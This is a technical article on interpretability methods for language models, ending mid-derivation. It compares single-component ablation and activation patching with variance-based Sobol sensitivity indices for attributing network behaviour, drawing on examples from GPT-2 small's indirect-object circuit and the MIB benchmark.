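# Variance-based sensitivity analysis and ablation as ways to attribute neural network behaviour to components

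## Components, ablation and what an attribution claims

Attribution means assigning a behaviour of a trained neural network to the internal parts that produce it. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to work out which algorithm a network's weights implement, usually do this by ablation. They disable one part, run the network again and record how the output changes. People who study large simulation models use variance-based sensitivity analysis, which varies many inputs together and divides the variance of the output among single inputs and combinations of them, in shares known as Sobol indices. Applied to a network, both procedures score each part, but they can rank the parts differently when the effect of one part depends on the state of the others, so researchers have to decide which ranking to trust.

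### The residual stream

Most of the evidence comes from transformers, the architecture behind current language models. A transformer takes a text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes a score, the logit, for every token that could come next. A higher logit means a higher probability. Between input and output, each position in the text has a vector called the residual stream. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe this vector as the sum of the original token embedding and the outputs of all earlier layers.

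Two kinds of component add to the stream. An attention head moves information between positions. It computes weights over the current and earlier positions, uses them to average vectors derived from the stream at those positions, and adds the result to the stream at the current position. An MLP (multilayer perceptron) layer works on one position at a time, passing the vector through a set of nonlinear neurons and adding the result. If x is the stream entering an attention layer and h_j(x) is the output of the layer's j-th head, the stream leaving the layer is x + Σ_j h_j(x). Textbooks usually stack the heads' outputs and multiply them by one matrix, but Elhage and colleagues show that splitting this matrix into one block per head gives exactly the same sum.

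Each head therefore has its own term, which an experimenter can replace with another vector without changing the other terms of the same layer. The effects of components on the answer need not add up, however, because later components process the altered stream nonlinearly. Attention weights pass through a softmax, MLP neurons have nonlinear activation functions, and a normalisation step rescales the whole vector before each layer and again before the logits.

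Researchers choose what counts as one component. The language model GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads and, by the count in *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024), 32,491 edges, which are connections between components. *Decomposing and Editing Predictions by Modeling Model Computation* (Shah, Ilyas and Mądry, 2024) treats convolutional filters as the components of one image model (22,720 of them) and single rows of weight matrices as the components of another (82,944).

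### The indirect object task

The standard test case comes from *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022). Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", GPT-2 small continues with "Mary". This task is called indirect object identification (IOI). Attributing the behaviour requires an output metric, a single number that measures it. For IOI this is usually the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". Averaged over 100,000 such sentences, the difference was 3.56, and the model preferred the right name 99.3% of the time.

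Wang and colleagues traced the behaviour to 26 heads in seven classes, which form the IOI circuit. A circuit is a subset of components and connections that carries out a task. At the second "John", duplicate token heads attend to the first "John" and write a signal that the name has occurred before. Induction heads deliver much the same signal less directly. In general, when a sequence contains A B … A, induction heads at the second A attend to B, the token that followed the first A. This works because previous token heads have copied information about each token to the next position.

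The remaining classes act at the end of the sentence, where the model has to produce a name. Four S-inhibition heads (S for subject) use the duplication signal to steer the three name mover heads away from "John". The name mover heads then attend to the remaining name and copy it to the output. Two negative name mover heads lower the logit of the name they attend to. Wang and colleagues speculate that this may keep the model from being overconfident. Eight backup name mover heads contribute little in normal operation but take over the copying when the name movers are disabled, an example of self-repair.

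### Four ways to replace a component

Ablation means overwriting a component's output with a value that carries no information about the current input. Li and Janson (2024) make this precise in *Optimal ablation for interpretability* by requiring the replacement to be statistically independent of the input. The common ablation operators differ only in where the replacement comes from.

Zero ablation replaces a component's output with a vector of zeros. It needs no data, but zero is an arbitrary choice when the component's usual output is not zero, and later layers may rely on that usual output as a constant. Wang and colleagues found that zero ablation gave noisy results.

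Mean ablation replaces a component's output with its average over a reference set of prompts. This removes information that varies across the set and keeps information that is constant, so the choice of set matters. For the IOI task, Wang and colleagues averaged over sentences with three unrelated names, because an average over ordinary IOI sentences would have preserved the information that one name occurs twice.

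Resample ablation replaces a component's output with its output on another, randomly chosen prompt. Later layers then receive a value that the component actually produces, but on a different prompt.

Activation patching also takes the value from another prompt, but one chosen to differ in a single respect. *PatchLens* (2026) illustrates it with three runs. The first is on "The Eiffel Tower is in", with the activations saved. The second is on "The Colosseum is in". The third repeats the second with one activation overwritten by its Eiffel Tower value. If the answer shifts from "Rome" towards "Paris", that activation carried the difference between the two prompts.

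The partner prompt shares most of its words with the original, so the patched value still holds some information about the input, and Li and Janson therefore class the technique as partial ablation. Usage is looser than these definitions. In *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) also use "activation patching" for zeroing and adding noise. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) gives "resample ablation" as another name for activation patching. The same paper distinguishes two directions of patching. Noising puts values from a corrupted prompt into a run on the clean one to find which changes break the behaviour, while denoising puts clean values into a corrupted run to find which changes restore it.

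As Shah and colleagues stress, none of these operators removes a component from the network. Later layers still receive a replacement for its output, and part of any measured effect may come from that replacement rather than from the loss of the original. Different operators can therefore give the same head different scores.

### Masks and scores

Some notation makes it easier to say what a score claims. Number the components from 1 to n. A mask m is a list of n zeros and ones, in which m_i = 1 means an ablated component i, and f(m) is the output metric under that mask, for one prompt or averaged over a set of them. The intact network is f(0). Writing e_i for the mask with a single one in place i, the one-at-a-time effect of component i is

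Δ_i = f(0) − f(e_i),

the fall in the metric when component i alone is out. A component that works against the behaviour can have a negative Δ_i. A joint ablation is a run whose mask contains several ones. GPT-2 small has 2^144 masks over its heads, roughly 2 × 10^43, and measuring every Δ_i uses 145 of them.

Taken narrowly, Δ_i reports one experiment, and there is little in it to dispute. But people rarely want only that. They rank heads by Δ_i and then keep the top of the list, or knock out a whole group, which is a step from masks they have run to masks they have not. Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, observe that nearly every study in the field makes this move. Shah and colleagues write the underlying claim out in full. In their definition an attribution is a set of weights w_i and a constant b such that, for every mask,

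f(m) ≈ b + Σ_i w_i (1 − m_i),

so that each component still in place contributes a fixed amount. If one-at-a-time effects are to serve as the weights, the formula becomes f(m) ≈ f(0) − Σ_i m_i Δ_i. A network for which this holds exactly is additive.

### When effects add up and when they do not

The two invented networks below each have two components, A and B, and the metric is a logit difference. Both networks have the same logit difference under three of the four masks.

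| Ablated | Additive network | Non-additive network |
|---|---|---|
| neither | 4 | 4 |
| A | 3 | 3 |
| B | 2 | 2 |
| A and B | 1 | −1 |

In both columns, Δ_A = 1 and Δ_B = 2. In the first, the joint ablation lowers the metric by 3, the sum of the single effects. In the second, it lowers the metric by 5, and the model now scores the wrong name above the correct one. The extra 2 is the interaction between A and B, the part of the joint effect that the single effects do not account for. Measuring A alone or B alone could not have revealed it, since the columns differ only in the last row.

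The same numbers show why it is hard to speak of a single effect of A in the second network. The effect of ablating A is 1 when B is intact and 2 − (−1) = 3 when B is already ablated. The score depends on the base state, meaning the state of all the other components when it is measured. Heimersheim and Nanda give an extreme example in which the output survives as long as A or B works. Noising either one alone changes nothing because the other is still clean, so both components score zero although together they produce the entire behaviour. Denoising detects both. If the output needs both A and B, noising detects both and denoising either one alone changes nothing.

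Vaidvanathan and colleagues prove that the effect of ablating a set of components equals the sum of the effects of ablating each one alone, plus one interaction term for every subset with two or more members. The number of interaction terms grows quickly with the number of components, and the 26 heads of the IOI circuit have 67,108,837. The theorem doesn't determine how large these terms are. They could all be zero, or they could cancel, and experiments are needed to find out whether they do.

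### Three senses of "reliable"

A good score should come out the same on a new sample of prompts. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, treat every score as an estimate of an average over all the prompts one might have drawn. They made 100 new datasets by sampling from the original with replacement, searched for the circuit again in each, and compared the results using the Jaccard index, which is the number of edges two circuits share divided by the number that occur in either. The index averaged 0.561 across three small language models and three tasks, which for two circuits of equal size means sharing about 72% of their edges. They tentatively propose 0.8 as the threshold for calling a circuit stable.

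Those circuits came from fast gradient approximations to patching. When Méloux and colleagues computed the effects exactly in GPT-2 small, an edge's effect still varied from prompt to prompt, with a standard deviation often close to half its mean. Some of the instability therefore comes from the network itself, and a better estimator won't remove it. This is probably the smaller part, because with that much spread, an average over 1,000 independent prompts has a standard error below 2% of its value, which would change the ranking only of edges with nearly equal effects.

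What one resamples also matters. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (Wu, Tonin and Cevher, 2026) extracted a separate circuit for each prompt in a subject-verb agreement task on GPT-2 small. The circuits fell into two groups according to the sentence template, with almost no overlap between the groups, so a score averaged over both templates might describe neither. Méloux and colleagues paraphrased whole datasets, compared the averaged circuits and found an overlap of 0.799, so averaging may be hiding the difference that Wu and colleagues saw.

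Reliability can also mean that a score predicts the results of new interventions. Shah and colleagues test this by ablating new random subsets of components and correlating the measured outputs with the outputs that the scores predict. Errors of scale don't lower a correlation, so a method can do well here and still misjudge how far the metric falls. Circuit researchers use a coarser test called faithfulness, in which they ablate everything outside the circuit and measure how much of the behaviour is left. When Wang and colleagues tested the IOI circuit this way, ablating only attention heads, 87% of the logit difference remained.

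The last sense is agreement with what is already known, meaning that parts known to matter should score high. Testing this requires a network whose circuit is known, and Mueller and colleagues trained a model that implements a specified IOI circuit. They use AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen true edge outranks a randomly chosen other edge, to measure how well a method separates the circuit's edges from the rest. In an ordinary trained network the true circuit is unknown, so researchers usually compare scores with an earlier finding, such as the 26 IOI heads. But Wang and colleagues found those heads largely by patching and ablation, and they report that the circuit fails the hardest of their own checks, so a new method that disagrees with their list is not necessarily wrong.

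An attribution can succeed in one of these senses and fail in another. The scores of the non-additive network above would be identical on every rerun, but they would predict a logit difference of 1 for the joint ablation, where the true value is −1. The opposite failure occurs in real models. On a task of completing a span of years with a later date, Méloux and colleagues changed two settings of one method and got circuits of 28 and 10 edges for Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct. The circuits had a Jaccard index of 0.086, or three shared edges. Yet their outputs differed from the full model's on 19% and 20% of prompts respectively, so they performed about equally well by that measure.

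Hanna and colleagues found a similar gap between the known-parts test and faithfulness. They compared edge attribution patching, which uses a single gradient to estimate the effect of patching each edge, with their own variant, which averages gradients along a path between the two prompts. Both methods produced circuits that shared most of their nodes with reference circuits from earlier work, but those from the single-gradient method were less faithful on many tasks. Node overlap counts every missing part equally, even though one missing connection can cut the path from the prompt to the answer.

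## The case for ablating one component at a time

The one-at-a-time effect Δ_i is useful mainly because it describes the network people run, with every component but one working as usual. If half the heads are ablated at once, the remaining heads process a residual stream unlike any they receive in normal operation, so it is less clear what we can infer from their behaviour about the intact model.

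The effect also has a sign. Vaidvanathan and colleagues measured it for every head in GPT-2 small on 1,000 IOI sentences, taking the replacement values from sentences with three unrelated names. The two negative name mover heads had effects of −1.25 and −0.83, so ablating either one made the model favour the right name more strongly. A score that recorded only the size of the effect would rank these two alongside heads that help.

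Ablating one component at a time is easy to reproduce. For n components, it takes n + 1 runs per prompt and requires no training or choice of which combinations to sample. Two people who use the same weights, prompts and replacement values will get the same numbers, up to rounding.

The number of runs becomes a problem when n is large. Scoring the edges of GPT-2 small instead of its heads takes 32,492 runs per prompt, or more than 32 million for a thousand prompts. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) point out in *AtP* that computation that grows in proportion to the number of components can be prohibitive for the largest language models. Most large-scale work therefore estimates the effects from gradients.

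### Estimating every effect from one gradient

Let a_i be the vector that component i outputs in the intact run and a_i′ its replacement. Let F(a_i) be the output metric as a function of this vector, with all later components free to respond. A first-order Taylor expansion around the intact run gives

F(a_i′) ≈ F(a_i) + ∇F(a_i) · (a_i′ − a_i),

and therefore

Δ_i ≈ ∇F(a_i) · (a_i − a_i′).

Attribution patching estimates all n effects in three passes, however large n is. One forward pass on each of the two prompts gives the vectors a_i and a_i′, and one backward pass gives the gradient for every component. Edge attribution patching (EAP) does the same for connections. For the edge from component u to component v, it multiplies the change in u's output by the gradient with respect to v's input.

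The formula extends a tangent line from a_i to a_i′, so it is inaccurate when the metric curves between them. This can easily happen in attention. Suppose a head divides its attention between two tokens, and the first token's score is 5 higher than the second's. The softmax gives the first token a weight of 0.993. If a replacement reverses the scores, the weight drops to 0.007, a fall of 0.987. The tangent line gives a fall of only 0.066, because the softmax is nearly flat at the starting point. The estimate can also miss almost the entire effect when a component affects the answer along several routes, because their slopes can add up to nearly zero at the starting point even though the full effects do not.

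Kramár and colleagues found two classes of failure in attribution patching. Both produce false negatives, which are components that matter but score close to zero. Their variant, AtP\*, makes one change to address each class, and they add a way to bound the probability that false negatives remain. Despite these failures, they found plain attribution patching much better than the other fast substitutes they tried. Mueller and colleagues, citing earlier work, say that attribution patching approximates the exact effects poorly, which is compatible with it being better than the other substitutes.

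Integrated gradients are another remedy. The method averages gradients at several points on the way to the replacement, instead of using one gradient at the starting point. In the attention example, five evenly spaced points give an estimated fall of 0.980, close to the true 0.987. EAP has two variants that use this method. EAP-IG-inputs, introduced by Hanna and colleagues, moves the input embeddings from one prompt towards the other, while EAP-IG-activations moves the internal activations. With five steps, the first needs about five times as many passes as plain EAP, and the second needs that many for each layer.

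EAP-IG-inputs produces one score per edge, like the exact procedure, but it averages over several states of the other components, while the exact procedure uses only one. This is because moving the input embeddings changes the state of the whole network, so most of the gradients come from base states between the two prompts. The resulting score is therefore not quite an estimate of Δ_i.

### One head against all heads

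Surprisingly few studies directly compare single and joint ablation. Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) did so in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, where they studied whether a model's internals on familiar inputs reveal how it will treat unfamiliar ones. They trained 270 small transformers to classify strings of brackets as valid or invalid. The training strings were compatible with both a counting rule, which requires equal numbers of opening and closing brackets, and a nesting rule, which also requires the brackets to close in a proper order. The test strings had equal numbers of opening and closing brackets in an improper order, such as "())(", so how a model classified them showed which rule it had learned.

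Models with attention heads that tracked nesting errors on the training distribution usually followed the nesting rule on the new strings. Li and colleagues then disabled attention patterns by making every head attend equally to all earlier tokens. Accuracy under the nesting rule fell in models with "violation-detecting" heads, which attend to positions where closing brackets outnumber opening ones. It rose in models with "sign-matching" heads, whose preference depends on whether the final token breaks the nesting condition. Both types of head were correlated with following the nesting rule, but only the first supported it. Li and colleagues found the same trend, with smaller effects, when they intervened on one head at a time.

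This is good evidence that single ablations can get the direction of effects right, but weaker evidence that they get the size right. The models had at most 12 heads, and the comparison plots only the head with the largest effect in each model. Single effects would also be smaller than the joint effect in an additive network where several heads each contribute a part. Testing additivity would require comparing the sum of the single effects with the joint effect, which the published comparison does not do.

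A second experiment in the same study used 79 larger models that turn English statements into questions. Li and colleagues identified heads that attend to the main verb's auxiliary, which the model should move to the front, and ablated them in the 59 models that had such heads. The average effect on new sentence types was below one percentage point, whether they ablated the heads together or one at a time. Single and joint ablation agree here too, but both effects were near zero.

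In the bracket models, the effect of an ablation also depends heavily on the prompts. Flattening all attention changed accuracy on new strings substantially but lowered accuracy on familiar ones by only 0.6% on average, and the two changes had a correlation of 0.24 across models. Li and colleagues suggest that redundant circuits may compensate on familiar data and become unreliable elsewhere. They conclude that a negative ablation result is weak evidence against a proposed mechanism. Researchers can still report Δ_i, as long as they name the prompts and do not infer that a head does nothing because removing it alone changed nothing.

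### Describing a network and choosing a set

People use the effects of ablating one component at a time for two purposes. One is to describe the intact network, and interactions between components can't make that description false. The objections to one-at-a-time effects apply mainly to the other purpose.

The second purpose is choosing a set of components, either to prune the ones that matter least or to keep the ones that matter most and call them a circuit. Ablating one component at a time is safe for this purpose in an additive network, where the k components with the smallest effects are the best k to remove.

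When components are redundant, removing the ones with the lowest single-ablation scores can be the worst choice. Suppose a metric of 4 consists of 3 points that survive as long as A or B works and 1 point that depends on C. Then Δ_A and Δ_B are both 0 and Δ_C is 1. If two components must be removed, these scores favour removing A and B, which leaves a metric of 1, while removing A and C would leave 3. Each score is still correct about the effect of removing that component alone. The backup heads in the IOI circuit suggest that trained networks contain this kind of redundancy.

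The assumption behind the second use is that f is close to additive between the states compared, which here means the intact run and the run with the whole set out. Vaidvanathan and colleagues give a formula for the interaction between a component and the paths around it, and the same algebra works for two heads A and B in one layer. Let δ_A and δ_B be the changes that ablation makes to their outputs, and let H̄ be the matrix of second derivatives of the metric with respect to the residual stream, averaged over the region between the four runs (neither head out, A out, B out, both out). Then

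Δ_AB − Δ_A − Δ_B = −δ_Aᵀ H̄ δ_B,

where Δ_AB is the joint effect. The interaction is small if either change is small, or if the rest of the network responds almost linearly in this region. It doesn't matter how curved the network is elsewhere.

Researchers can therefore make the assumption more plausible by comparing prompts that differ very little. On a subject-verb agreement task whose two prompts differ by one word, Vaidvanathan and colleagues ranked the heads of GPT-2 small by noising and again by denoising, which measures each head against the opposite base state. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.996, compared with 0.509 on the IOI task with unrelated names. These correlations reflect how each head interacts with the rest of the network, not how pairs of heads interact, but the same curvature produces both kinds of interaction.

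Gradient methods also assume that the metric is nearly linear along component i's own change, which a Taylor estimate of Δ_i needs to be accurate. This is separate from additivity, the assumption that changing one component does not alter another's effect. The metric x·y is linear in each variable but not additive, so the gradient gives each single effect exactly, yet their sum differs from the joint effect. With x² + y², which is additive but curved, the true single effects sum to the joint effect, but the gradient estimates them inaccurately. Better gradient methods can fix errors from curvature but not from a lack of additivity.

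In real networks, additivity holds only roughly. Shah and colleagues ablated random sets of 5% of the convolutional filters in the image model ResNet-50, and predicted the outputs by summing the effects of ablating each filter alone. The average correlation between prediction and outcome was 0.34. Summing did better than the other three simple methods they tried, including the gradient version, but much worse than a method they fitted directly to joint ablations. Single effects evidently carry some information about joint effects, but not enough for their sum to predict them reliably.

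### The MIB benchmark

If scores rank the components in roughly the right order, they may select an adequate circuit even when the predicted size of the effect is wrong. MIB, a benchmark by Mueller and colleagues, measures how well scores select circuits. Its circuit track covers four tasks (IOI, two-digit arithmetic, multiple-choice questions about colours, and school science questions) and four language models from GPT-2 small to Llama-3.1 8B. Each prompt has a fixed partner prompt that supplies the replacement values, and a private test set guards against tuning.

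A method has to score the edges of the network, or larger units that the benchmark converts into edges. The benchmark then builds circuits of increasing size, from 0.1% of the edges upwards, and patches everything outside each circuit. If m(C) is the logit difference that circuit C produces, m(N) that of the full network and m(∅) that of the network with everything patched, the faithfulness of C is

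(m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(N) − m(∅)).

Faithfulness is 1 when the circuit reproduces the full network's logit difference. MIB plots faithfulness against the share of edges kept and derives two scores from the curve. CPR is the area under the curve, which rewards methods for finding components that help performance. CMD is the area between the curve and 1, so lower is better, and outperforming the full model worsens the score.

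The table shows CMD for the three task-model combinations on which Mueller and colleagues ran exact edge patching, and AUROC for their model with a known IOI circuit. All methods use replacement values from the partner prompt.

| Method | IOI, GPT-2 small | IOI, Qwen-2.5 | Multiple choice, Qwen-2.5 | AUROC, known circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.44 |
| Exact edge patching | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.36 | 0.28 |
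| EAP | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.07 | 0.73 |
| EAP-IG-inputs | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.71 |
| EAP-IG-activations | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.81 |
| Uniform gradient sampling | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.20 | 0.74 |

Methods that score each edge separately do very well here. Mueller and colleagues rate EAP-IG-inputs best on average across all tasks and models, and on IOI its CMD is within 0.04 of perfect for all four language models. Scoring whole heads and layers works much worse, probably because adding a head or layer to the circuit also adds all its outgoing edges. Attribution patching at that level has a CMD of 0.38 on IOI in GPT-2 small.

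However, a method can have a low CMD and still do badly on circuits small enough for a person to study, which mostly have fewer than 2% of the edges. The area is measured over the share of edges kept, on a linear scale, so circuits below that size account for only 2% of it. A method could fail completely on them, match the model perfectly at larger sizes and still score 0.02.

The row for exact edge patching is harder to explain. The method computes the true one-at-a-time effects that EAP only estimates, yet it comes first in one column and far behind in the others. Mueller and colleagues mention that its long running time forced them to use fewer examples, and that effects measured independently may not predict what happens when many edges are patched together. The smaller sample seems an incomplete explanation, because noise should pull AUROC towards 0.5, and 0.28 is well below that, so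 the true edges tended to rank below the others. Whatever the cause, closeness to Δ_i alone can't explain the success of the gradient methods. EAP-IG-inputs may also benefit from averaging over intermediate states, although nobody has isolated this effect on MIB.

Scoring edges jointly has not consistently outperformed other methods. Li and Janson's uniform gradient sampling learns a mask over all edges at once, ablating many of them together, so it is sensitive to interactions. It matches the best methods on IOI but does worse on the multiple-choice task, and it ran out of memory on the larger models.

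A public competition later in 2025 added eight methods to the circuit track. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports that the strongest entries mostly built on the same edge scores. One team averaged the three EAP variants with a learned mask and reached a CPR of 2.43 on IOI in GPT-2 small, compared with 2.30 for exact edge patching and 1.85 for EAP-IG-inputs. Another resampled the training data and dropped edges whose scores changed sign between samples, which helped most on CMD. A third scored whole paths from input to output. Arad and colleagues saw no clear winner. RelP, which *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) tested on MIB with Llama 3.1, is also a gradient method.

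Some methods on MIB ablate components jointly by using learned masks, but no baseline or competition entry divides the variance of the output among components. The resampling entry comes closest, but it measures variation across prompts rather than across states of the other components. Sensitivity analysts would object that changing one factor at a time leaves nearly all combinations of factors unexplored, but variance-based attribution has not yet been tested on MIB.

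## The case for decomposing variance

In *How to Avoid a Perfunctory Sensitivity Analysis* (2010), Saltelli and Annoni give a geometric argument that one-at-a-time designs leave most combinations of inputs unexplored. They meant it as a "convincing and possibly definitive argument" against such designs. Suppose each of a model's n inputs ranges from 0 to 1, so that every combination of values is a point in an n-dimensional cube. An analyst starts at the centre and moves one input at a time by up to 1/2 in either direction. Every point on these paths lies in the ball that just touches the faces of the cube. The ball fills 79% of the cube in 2 dimensions (a disc in a square), 52% in 3 and 0.25% in 10. In *Why So Many Published Sensitivity Analyses Are False* (2017), Saltelli, Aleksankina and colleagues add that the true coverage is even lower, because the paths form a cross and leave the rest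 of the ball empty.

Varying one input at a time can miss important behaviour that appears only when several inputs change together. In UABDivulga's *Most published sensitivity analyses are wrong* (2016), Saltelli gives the example of a chemical reaction that becomes explosive only for a particular combination of inputs. An analyst who moves each input alone away from safe central values will never see the explosion.

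Volume is an odd measure of this danger, though, because a thousand random points have no volume either, and a thousand random masks are a tiny fraction of the 2^144 masks over the heads of GPT-2 small. Random sampling works because it gives an unbiased estimate of an average over the whole cube. The error of that estimate depends on the number of samples and the spread of the output, and hardly at all on the fraction of the cube visited. One-at-a-time runs give no such estimate unless the model has a special form. Saltelli and colleagues exempt linear models. For ablation, additivity is enough, because each component is either present or absent and the model's response between those two states doesn't matter.

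### One corner of the cube

Ablation either keeps or removes each of the n components, so the possible masks are the corners of an n-dimensional cube. Ablating one component at a time covers only the corner for the intact network and the n corners next to it. For 10 components, that is 11 of 1,024 corners.

People who only run the intact network can reply that they don't care about the other 1,013. In simulation models, inputs such as rainfall or a reaction rate vary or aren't known exactly, so the real system could be anywhere in the cube. But we know whether an attention head is present. All the variance in a random ablation experiment comes from the experimenter, so a finding that some head accounts for 30% of it depends partly on how the experimenter chose the masks.

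Some of the literature on sensitivity analysis supports this reply. Norton, in *An Introduction to Sensitivity Assessment of Simulation Models*, points out that questions about sensitivity need not involve uncertainty, and that one must be willing to assume that parameters can be treated as random variables. Sobol′ (2001), in *Global sensitivity indices for nonlinear mathematical models and their Monte Carlo estimates*, describes his indices as a tool for studying a model as a whole rather than its solution at one chosen input.

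The reply seems right when the aim is to describe the intact network, but weaker when the aim is to choose a set of components. The 26-head IOI circuit leaves out 118 of the 144 heads, and single ablations are weak evidence about what happens that far from the intact network. Random masks may not be much better. If each head has a 1/2 chance of being absent, a typical mask removes about 72 heads, so neither the intact network nor the circuit resembles a typical sampled state.

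### Splitting the output into uncorrelated terms

The first step in variance-based analysis is to choose a probability distribution for the inputs. In the simplest version for a network, each component is present or absent with probability 1/2, independently of the others. The derivation below works for any independent inputs X = (X_1, …, X_n), and E is the average over them.

The first term is the overall mean, f_∅ = E[f(X)]. Next comes one term for each input,

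f_i(X_i) = E[f(X) | X_i] − f_∅,

which is the amount by which the average output shifts once we know the value of input i. Each pair of inputs then gets a term for whatever their single terms leave out:

f_ij(X_i, X_j) = E[f(X) | X_i, X_j] − f_i(X_i) − f_j(X_j) − f_∅.

Triples and larger sets follow the same pattern, in which each new term is a conditional average minus the terms of all smaller subsets. The last term, for all n inputs together, takes up whatever is left, so the terms add up exactly to the original function:

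f(X) = f_∅ + Σ_i f_i(X_i) + Σ_{i<j} f_ij(X_i, X_j) + … + f_{12…n}(X_1, …, X_n).

The functional ANOVA (analysis of variance) decomposition, also called the Sobol-Hoeffding decomposition, writes a function of n inputs as a sum of 2^n terms. Sobol' (1990), in *On sensitivity estimation for nonlinear mathematical models*, proved a theorem about this decomposition and proposed a sampling algorithm for estimating a function's sensitivity to any group of its inputs.

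If we average a term over any one of its inputs and hold the others fixed, we get zero. For f_i this follows directly from the definition. For f_ij, averaging over X_j turns E[f(X) | X_i, X_j] into E[f(X) | X_i] and removes f_j, leaving E[f(X) | X_i] − f_i(X_i) − f_∅, which is zero. The same argument works for larger sets of inputs.

It follows that any two different terms are uncorrelated. At least one input must appear in one of them and not in the other. Average their product over that input first. The term without it stays constant, the term with it averages to zero, and so the product does too. This step relies on independence, because fixing the other inputs must not change the distribution of the one we average over. When we square the decomposition and take the mean, all the cross terms therefore vanish, and

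Var f = Σ_i Var f_i + Σ_{i<j} Var f_ij + … + Var f_{12…n}.

With two components the terms are easy to write out. Let s_A be 1 when component A is present and −1 when it is absent, and likewise for B. Any metric on the four masks has the form

f = c + c_A s_A + c_B s_B + c_AB s_A s_B.

The variables s_A, s_B and s_A s_B each have mean 0 and variance 1, so the variance of each term is its squared coefficient. The coefficient c_A is half the difference between the average metric with A present and the average with A absent. The coefficient c_AB is the metric's value for the intact network plus its value for the network without either component, minus the two values with one component missing, all divided by 4.

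The non-additive network from the first table (4 when intact, 3 without A, 2 without B, −1 without both) has a mean of 2 and the coefficients c_A = 1, c_B = 1.5 and c_AB = −0.5. The variance is 1 + 2.25 + 0.25 = 3.5. Ablating both components lowers the metric by 2 more than the sum of the single effects, and c_AB is that 2 divided by −4. Both numbers describe the same interaction. It appears entirely in the last row when effects are measured from the intact network, whereas the ANOVA decomposition spreads it evenly over the four masks.

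### First-order and total indices

Dividing each variance by the total gives the Sobol indices. The first-order index of input i and the index of the pair i, j are

S_i = Var f_i / Var f and S_ij = Var f_ij / Var f,

and larger sets have indices of the same kind. Over all sets, the indices sum to 1. Homma and Saltelli (1996), in *Importance measures in global sensitivity analysis of nonlinear models*, introduced the total index T_i, which is the sum of the indices of every set that contains i. With three inputs, T_1 = S_1 + S_12 + S_13 + S_123.

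In the example, S_A = 0.29, S_B = 0.64 and S_AB = 0.07, so T_A = 0.36 and T_B = 0.71. The total indices sum to 1.07 because both include the interaction.

S_i lies between 0 and T_i, which is at most 1. The difference T_i − S_i measures how much of an input's influence depends on other inputs. Sobol′ illustrates a large difference with a model whose inputs are the amounts of two chemical elements. Each element may have a small index on its own while the pair has a large one, which suggests that the output depends mainly on compounds containing both. He warns that ranking inputs by S_i is inadequate when the first-order indices sum to much less than 1. Many early studies had only such a ranking, often from FAST, which estimates S_i by making each input oscillate at its own frequency.

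The same definitions apply to a group of inputs treated as one, so they can give a score for a whole layer of a network. The total index of a group is 1 minus the share of variance that the remaining inputs account for among themselves. It isn't the sum of the members' total indices, because that would count some interactions more than once.

If a network is additive, the indices add little to the single effects. Every interaction term is zero, and

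S_i = T_i = Δ_i² / Σ_j Δ_j².

Ranking by the index then gives the same order as ranking by the size of Δ_i, but the scores are further apart. The additive network in the first table had single effects of 1 and 2, and its indices are 0.2 and 0.8. In such a network, a head with an effect of −1.25, like the stronger of the two negative name movers, would get the same index as a head with an effect of +1.25.

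### AND, OR and XOR

Three hypothetical networks show what the indices contribute when effects are not additive. Each has two components, and its metric is 1 or 0 depending on which of them are present.

| Network | Metric is 1 when | Δ_A, Δ_B | S_A, S_B | S_AB | T_A, T_B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND | both are present | 1, 1 | 1/3, 1/3 | 1/3 | 2/3, 2/3 |
| OR | at least one is present | 0, 0 | 1/3, 1/3 | 1/3 | 2/3, 2/3 |
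| XOR | exactly one is present | −1, −1 | 0, 0 | 1 | 1, 1 |

The OR network is the strongest argument for variance indices. Single ablation gives each of its two redundant components, A and B, a score of zero. Variance indices detect them because half of the random masks remove B, and under those masks the output depends entirely on whether A is present.

However, the AND network, which needs both components, has the same Sobol indices of every order as the OR network, which needs only one. The coefficients c_A and c_B are 1/4 in both networks. The interaction coefficient c_AB is 1/4 for AND and −1/4 for OR, but squaring removes the difference. The indices match because swapping "present" with "absent" and output 1 with output 0 turns one network into the other, and this swap leaves the distribution of masks unchanged when each component is present half the time. With a different ablation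 probability the indices would differ, but they would still not show the sign of the interaction. Single ablation does distinguish the networks, since ablating either component has an effect of 1 for AND and 0 for OR.

XOR shows why S_i alone is not enough. The average metric is 1/2 whether or not A is present, so S_A is zero. But the output changes every time A does, so T_A is 1. Single ablation also detects both components, since removing either one from the intact network raises the metric from 0 to 1. The negative sign of the ablation effect gives the direction of this change, which the indices do not.

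A mixed case from the previous section shows what these properties mean for pruning. The metric is 4 when every component works, with 3 points that require A or B and 1 point that requires C. Removing A or B alone loses nothing, so pruning two components by their single effects would remove both, which is the worst choice because it leaves only 1 point. The total indices are 0.58 for A, 0.58 for B and 0.13 for C, so pruning by them would remove C and either A or B, which keeps 3 points, the best possible result. Single ablation works better when only one component must be removed, because it would lead to removing A or B, which loses nothing, while the total indices would lead to removing C, which loses a point.

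Variance indices are therefore not always better for choosing what to remove, even in a highly redundant network. They reflect a component's importance in an average damaged network. Removing a single component leaves the network close to intact, so the intact network is the relevant baseline.

### One component at a time from many base states

The total index has another formula, which makes the comparison with ordinary ablation simpler. Let X′ be the same as X except that input i has a new, independent draw. Then

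T_i = E[(f(X) − f(X′))²] / (2 Var f).

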